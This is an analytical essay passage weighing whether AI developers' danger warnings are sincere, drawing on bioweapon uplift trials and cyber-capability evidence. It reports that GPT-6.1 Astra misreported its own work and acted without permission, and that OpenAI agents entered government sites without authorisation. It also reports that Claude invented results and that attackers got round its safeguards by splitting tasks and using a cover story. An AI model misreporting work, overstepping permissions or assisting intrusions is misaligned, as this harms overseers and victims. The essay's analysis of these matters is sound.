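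Some warnings commit a company to spending money. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched the model the same month, and the warning reads like praise for it. But the label also obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, which a company would not want to pay for without some reason. However, OpenAI writes the framework, so it can change that obligation.

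### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

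OpenAI lost some sales and some of its lead by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but probably not much of either. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, Gangwar (2026) pointed out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Customers already had a very new product, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

OpenAI may also have gained something. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) had reported Altman's view that a shift towards safety would require sacrifices worth making to maintain confidence in American developers. However, few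 companies would choose to announce, the day before a conference for their customers, that their next product deceives people.

A shortage of computing capacity is another possible explanation. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by holding back a model. But a shortage would be a better reason to postpone the release than to cancel it. A simpler explanation is that a model that misreports its own work is a bad product, and OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

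The shelving is strong evidence that OpenAI found the misbehaviour it described, because a company has little reason to invent such a fault. It is much weaker evidence of strategic value, because an army has little use for a system that oversteps its orders.

In the previous week OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that it paused evaluation of them as well. This could have been much more expensive than shelving one release. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. But a company can say this whether or not it is true. To judge how much OpenAI gave up, an outsider would need to know how long the pause lasted and what OpenAI's computers did in the meantime.

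### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in an essay about slowing AI development, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

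Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, commended Amodei for publishing the essay but was less impressed by the length of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thought this figure slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research did not stop, so improvements its staff discover during the six weeks can go into the model when training begins.

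Lifland was more impressed by another of Anthropic's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland's model predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic also has to accept the delay again with each new model, so outsiders will get many chances to see whether the company is serious.

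The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much time the delay gives everyone else. A company could still lose a lot of revenue by releasing a product six weeks late, even if the delay hardly changes the course of AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft of model weights, and warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

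Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported the disclosure on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. The disclosure probably concerns the same delay as the essay. If so, Anthropic told the people who might lose money from the delay before it told the general public.

A prospectus is also more reliable than an essay on a personal website, because investors can sue over false statements in it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with situations like this, where people can lie but face a penalty for it. The threat of a lawsuit makes it more likely that the delay was real. It lends less support to the warning about revenue, because companies routinely list everything that might go wrong so that investors can't complain later.

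The delay probably brought Anthropic some benefits too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits had chosen the company because of some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes appeal to customers and the media as well. He sees this as a way to push competitors to behave better, since they will copy whatever attracts good staff. This may well work, but if restraint attracts recruits and customers, companies that aren't worried about the danger will also practise it, and officials will learn less from it about what any company believes.

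Anthropic's pause in pretraining may have a more mundane explanation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the pause as cover, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Neither commenter could settle the question from outside the company.

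Anthropic's reassignment of staff is harder to explain as a natural gap between projects. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects. These employees are expensive, and they cannot do frontier work while they are working on safety.

In September, however, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering launching a model to counter GPT-6 Astra, only a week after Amodei had called for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

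Together, the delay and the staff moves are moderately good evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings. The publicity and the doubts about cost put the delay closer to the 46% row of the table than to the 81% row. Anthropic has not trained the next model yet, so the delay can't show what that model is able to do. It can only show what the company expects, including that foreign spies will want to steal the model.

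### How audiences respond in practice

People may not reason as the formula recommends. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, notes that researchers have struggled to measure the effect of a costly signal because so many other things usually happen before or alongside it. Quek found gaps between senders and receivers of such signals. A developer could therefore make a real sacrifice that officials overlook, or impress them with a small one.

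*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tested the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from AI's present harms. In three online experiments, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or described its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout.

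That result counts against Kayser-Bril's argument about distraction, at least for ordinary readers who see a few headlines. It is less relevant to premise 2, because worrying about AI is different from believing that AI is powerful or that the state should support the companies that make it. To test premise 2, an experimenter could give two randomly chosen groups of officials the same account of what a model had done, add the developer's warning to one group's copy, and ask both groups how capable the model was and whether the government should buy it, restrict it or do neither. Using officials matters because a procurement officer and a newspaper reader may draw opposite conclusions from the same warning.

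### Why a test is worth more than another statement

An independent test is better evidence than a statement because its result depends mainly on the model. A developer that wants attention can easily publish another essay, but it can't make its model find software flaws beyond the model's ability. In the table, a positive test raises the official's belief from 30% to 89%, and the official doesn't have to guess the developer's motives or add up what it sacrificed.

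Testing also lets officials draw conclusions from a developer's silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If developers can prove what their models do, those with the most striking results have a reason to disclose them. Officials will then expect less of the developers who stay silent, which gives those with the next-best results a reason to disclose too, and so on. A company that announces an extraordinary ability and refuses to let anyone check it should therefore lose credibility. But a company can have good reasons to refuse, such as the risk that testers will leak details of an attack. CSET notes that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

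The value of a positive result depends on the test's error rate. Suppose the test gives a positive result for 30% of harmless models instead of 5%. Out of 100 models, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag 21, so a positive result would raise the official's belief to only 56%. If a developer publishes a model's successes without error rates, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos, an official can't tell which case applies.

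Evaluators can also be more or less independent of the developer, which may choose the tests, pay the people who run them or decide how much they can see. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are promised roughly the same access as its employees. That should make bad results harder to hide, but the evaluators still need the company's permission to be there.

If the ability is real, however, a test can advertise it far better than a warning can. A government that tests models for their national security uses, as Anthropic asked it to in 2025, protects itself against exaggeration, but if a model passes, the government's own experts will have demonstrated the model's value.

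## The evidence behind the biological-weapon warnings

According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that frontier developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. The worry is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon they would otherwise have failed to make. Premise 5 of the advertisement argument holds that the warnings go beyond the evidence. Testing that premise for biology requires asking how much models help and what anyone had measured when the companies issued their warnings.

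An uplift study compares two groups of people doing the same task. Researchers usually assign people at random to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. If the group with the model scores an average of 60% and the other group 30%, the uplift is 2×. Researchers need the group without the model because textbooks and websites already contain a great deal of biology, and a model that only repeats them gives an attacker little new information.

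A study's result depends heavily on the task it sets. Test questions show what information a model can provide. A written plan shows whether a person can get that information from the model and organise it, but experts still have to judge whether the plan would work. Laboratory studies test whether people can do the practical work, such as keeping cells alive, which often depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Even these studies usually leave out how an attacker would obtain materials and avoid attention.

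### The box at the White House

In April 2023, before anyone had published a controlled study of this kind, the biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande went to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing of the White House, to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. He brought a sealed box holding a dozen test tubes. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes contained ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

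The work behind the briefing began when Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to probe its models for dangerous knowledge. Casagrande (2023) described the tests to the Senate in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but got almost every question right at least sometimes.

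Anthropic left Casagrande free to brief the government on these findings, according to the Bloomberg article quoted in Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024). To make the point vivid, he asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, to buy synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens the chatbot had suggested. Bloomberg identifies the chatbot as Anthropic's Claude, but Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, says Esvelt used OpenAI's ChatGPT. The difference matters a little for the advertisement argument, because a company gains more from a frightening demonstration of its own product than of a competitor's.

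The box was a prop, and the demonstration had no comparison group, so it could not show that Claude or ChatGPT had told Esvelt anything he couldn't have found with a search engine. He was also an expert who hardly needed the help. The materials would have needed skilled laboratory work to become infectious. On the blog Chemjobber, a chemist scornfully remarked that it is "easy to fool non-scientists". The demonstration did show that an MIT professor could buy the DNA without much trouble, which is a weakness in how companies sell DNA.

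Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* says that the stunt alarmed the officials and made them aware of the danger. In July Dario Amodei took the biological warning to the Senate, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that Anthropic had also raised it with the United Nations Security Council. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn included measures on biological risk, as CSET noted at the time. Former officials told the Washington Post, whose report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term.

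Nobody has shown that the box caused any of this, and officials who had just lived through a pandemic had other reasons to worry about viruses. But if the briefing was an advertisement, its audience sought protection from the product, and none of these accounts mentions an official who wanted to use it.

### The first comparisons

Casagrande told the Senate in December 2023 that models "that could truly aid misuse" might exist within a year. He inferred this from the progress models had already made. Gryphon had also tested versions of a model that imitated those of several months or a year earlier, and they answered its questions much less well. He admitted that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to show how much the models helped.

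He described a small comparison that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had run with Gryphon's help. Teams of researchers planned a biological attack on paper, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. In the preliminary results, teams with a model planned the operations significantly better but did no better on the science. When RAND published the study in January 2024, it reported no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans.

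OpenAI published its own study that month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and asked them questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

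### Better than the virologists

By 2025 the models had become much better at answering questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, and many questions include images. To get a question right, test-takers must pick every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

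That result is impressive but weak evidence about weapons. Virologists who score 22% on the test can still grow viruses, so the test doesn't measure everything that laboratory work requires. Anthropic called the test saturated because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the experts' average, but a later model, Claude Opus 4, scored higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most published tests of this type, but counts the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception.

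### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These safeguards included filters that block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter protection against theft of the model.

The most direct evidence came from a planning trial, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the control group's score.

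Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was within the lower limit, and every participant still made critical errors. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

No result in this trial could have reached the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which was out of reach too if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could have reassured Anthropic, but it could not have shown that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard.

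The other tests gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology exercises, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign of the dangerous ability, and 0.72 on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

Anthropic's policy required it to apply the stricter safeguards unless it could establish that a model was far enough below the danger level. It said that it had not established this for Claude Opus 4, and that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had been preparing them before this model because it expected some model to need them soon.

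"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "we have shown it". A company cannot rule out an ability if it runs no tests or if all its tests have become too easy. An official who hears the weaker claim learns that a developer has lost some of its reasons to feel reassured. The official would need a positive result on a difficult test to learn that the ability exists, and Anthropic says such tests are harder to run and typically involve human uplift trials.

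Few companies were running such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic's trial and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison seems to cover only recent models, since OpenAI had run its own study in 2024.

Anthropic's public wording stayed close to its results. In September 2025, it wrote that its models were showing "clearer warning signs", but called an AI-assisted biological attack a low-probability event. It also disclosed a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude, and said it saw no sign that Claude helped. The group without Claude did surprisingly well, which made Anthropic doubt that tacit knowledge was as big an obstacle as many people thought. By September 2025, Anthropic was helping to sponsor a much larger trial.

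### 153 novices in a laboratory

That trial remains the best evidence available. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off.

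Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models may still have helped a little. Among people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. More people with models also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked except one. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

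Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results make a very large uplift from those models unlikely, but they don't make a moderate one unlikely.

Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models and 12% of the others would succeed. Evidently, people outside the frontier developers overestimate what models can do in a laboratory too. The developers helped pay for the trial through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the researchers registered the main measure in advance. A company that wanted only to spread alarm would have been foolish to sponsor a study that could embarrass it, as this one did.

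Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested many of the same models and got a very different result. They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

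Some of this uplift may reflect the models' abilities more than those of the people using them, since the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. The sample was also small. Ten people without scientific training answered most of the written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the longer exercises. But the uplift was more than 4× at a computer and unclear in the laboratory, which shows how badly test scores can mislead someone assessing the risk of weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar contrast and suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices.

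### Wrong advice

Many readers concluded from the laboratory trial that tacit knowledge protects the public. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

Rodriguez and colleagues examined a task in which participants had to join pieces of DNA. Choosing the right pieces requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the problem. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 who finished were therefore 41% of the participants who could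 have succeeded, rather than 21%.

The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. In October, Mak and two other SecureBio scientists had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

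This makes the 2025 result less reassuring about today's models, but it doesn't show that they would produce more successes, because people who received better advice might still have failed in the lab. Repeating the trial with today's models would test this. SecureBio also earns its income from biosecurity, and an organisation like that is more likely to look for reasons to worry than for reassurance.

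### The newest models

By December 2026, the models in the large laboratory trial were about a year and a half old, and developers had replaced them several times. The newest human trial provides much weaker evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the American developer Reflection, describes a small test in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices.

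The test cannot support that conclusion because it compared two models with each other. Reflection describes no group that had only the internet, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. Reflection itself mentions the small sample and an outlier that distorted the results, which are further reasons not to draw a conclusion. Critics say developers have a motive to overstate danger when they seek attention, but wanting to release a model is also a motive to understate it. Reflection says it has only begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

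The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute had found models getting better at biology questions while still struggling to design a complete piece of engineered DNA. Anthropic reported in September that it had found five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying research (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). These cases show that people with training bring sensitive work to the models, but not how much the models helped.

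### Which warnings the evidence supports

The warnings of 2023 went further than the evidence. Casagrande's box suggested that chatbots had already made pandemics easier to start, but the controlled studies published over the following year found no clear uplift. He also forecast that truly helpful models might arrive in 2024. Anthropic's pilot suggests this was at least premature for laboratory work, though a pilot with eight people is weak evidence. Independent experts have overstated the case as well. Hersman and Nelson wrote in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (February 2026) that AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons. The laboratory trial is dated six days later.

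Anthropic's 2025 statements fit the evidence much better. The company said that its models were improving, that it could no longer rule out a serious danger, and that its safeguards were a precaution. Its tests supported all three claims, so premise 5 fails for these statements. The weakness was in a planning trial that could not have confirmed the danger. That flaw is a reason to run better trials, but it does not suggest that Anthropic exaggerated.

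Nobody has yet tested most of what people now fear. No published laboratory trial has studied novices using models from late 2026, and very little has been published on how much models help trained scientists or organised groups. Hersman and Nelson complain that developers concentrate on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglect chemical weapons and explosives. The system card for Claude Opus 4 supports their criticism on chemical weapons, since Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own for them.

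The evidence for Altman's warning that AI could help someone create a new pathogen is also thin. In 2025 researchers used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect only bacteria. The blogger eukaryote argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that the model had mostly produced variations on a virus it was trained heavily on, but still thinks the research should stop.

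Governments could commission the missing trials themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that agencies learn to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. The United States has been losing people who could do this in biology. The Trump administration cut the White House biosecurity team soon after taking office in 2025, and The Jerusalem Post reported that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity.

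## The evidence behind the cyber warnings

Warnings about hacking are easier to check than warnings about biological weapons, because a tester can run an attack against a spare computer and see whether it works. Hacking warnings usually combine three claims: that models can carry out attacks, that real attackers benefit from using models, and that the harm could be catastrophic. Each claim needs its own evidence, and refuting one does not refute the others.

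In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, government agencies and other organisations. According to the report, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and banned the group's accounts over the following ten days.

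The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

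Some security researchers dismissed the announcement as marketing. Anthropic had called the campaign the first of its kind and argued that the abilities the attackers used also made Claude crucial for defence. It named no victims and listed none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to check its account. The 80 to 90% estimate came from records that only Anthropic could see.

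But much of what Anthropic disclosed makes poor advertising. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check everything. They relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic also admitted that the attackers had got past its safeguards with a simple cover story. It had informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations, which could have contradicted Anthropic if it had made up the attack.

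The campaign is therefore fairly good evidence that attackers were using AI successfully by 2025. As with Casagrande's box of test tubes, it is unclear how much AI helped, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without Claude.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic made a much bigger claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

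An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data, for example, or take control of a machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous flagship, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

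Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked Mythos to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. Another copy of Mythos then judged whether the result was real and interesting. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 altogether. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

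Besides keeping the model from general release, Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because the software's makers had not yet repaired them. For some, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document and almost certain not to match any other. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April and did not invent the discovery afterwards. The hash can't show whether the flaw is serious.

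Anthropic made the model available to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a restricted release of a similar model.

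Premise 1 of the advertisement argument, that the warning describes an ability of military or intelligence use, is easy to support here. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and that such capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

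### What a count of flaws leaves out

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had not published a comparison with existing tools or a rate of false positives, which are reports of flaws that turn out not to be flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a similar complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), calling the published successes a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports, but that figure is not a false-positive rate.

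Suppose that models A and B each report 1,000 flaws, and that an expert needs two hours to check each report. If 900 of A's reports and only 50 of B's are correct, the expert spends about 2.2 hours per real flaw with A and 40 hours with B. A project run by a few volunteers might do better to ignore B, yet both developers could truthfully announce that their models had reported 1,000 flaws. Even A would have added only 50 real flaws if older software would have found the other 850.

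Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that a Mythos scan had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team found that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real but minor vulnerability. He concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

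Stenberg did, however, consider other AI tools far better than traditional ones, and they had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Those fixes had removed the easier flaws before Mythos searched the code. Five reports are also too few to establish an error rate, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among the roughly twenty lesser bugs in the same scan.

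Anthropic partly answered Khlaaf on 22 May, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found 1,587 to be real. The false-positive share was therefore about 9%, much closer to model A than to model B. It may be different for the nearly 17,000 flaws that Mythos had rated less serious.

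The severity ratings were less reliable. The reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of the flaws as high or critical, which is 69% of the real ones, so exact agreement must have been well below April's 89%. The software's maintainers were even more sceptical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger in September. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. This gives some support to premise 5, that the warnings go beyond the evidence. The flaws were mostly real, but Anthropic had announced them using a model's ratings, which overstated their severity.

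Garrity, whose employer sells data about software flaws, also found that the ledger listed only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. But the ledger is a poor guide to the model's ability, because people still have to check each flaw, report it and write the repair. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A finding can be real even if nobody has had time to fix it, but outsiders can't examine it while Anthropic keeps the details secret.

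Other critics suggested that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. This is plausible, since Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, note that officials gave limited computing power as one important reason when the White House reportedly held up a wider rollout. However, a company short of computing power can raise its prices or limit each customer's use without checking who its customers are. Anthropic was still checking in October, when it invited security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic was probably both worried and short of computing power, so the limited release is weaker evidence of worry than it seemed.

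### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also asked it to take over an entire simulated company network, a task that requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to succeed, and did so in three of ten attempts.

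The institute soon tested a newer version of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published the results in May in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | 32-step company network | Second, previously unsolved network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

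Each model had only ten attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six on the company network. The tests were also easier than a real attack. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded from its first test that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

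Still, a government body with no model to sell ran these tests, and they confirmed an ability that hardly existed a year earlier. They also supported Anthropic's prediction that other models would soon catch up. On 5 May, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Competitors' progress made Anthropic look less indispensable, which a company advertising itself to governments would not want.

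Mozilla supplied the most impressive evidence from real software. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reported that an early version of Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single release of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in an earlier release. Schneier, who had complained about the highlight reel, called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

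Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the company filtered out false positives. Its system had the model write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, and discarded any it couldn't reproduce. Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April they fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

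Mozilla was working with Anthropic and may have enjoyed the attention, but a browser maker has little reason to exaggerate the number of security flaws in its own product. Mozilla had also greatly improved its own methods over the same months, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit for finding them. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker would normally have to combine several flaws to break in. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

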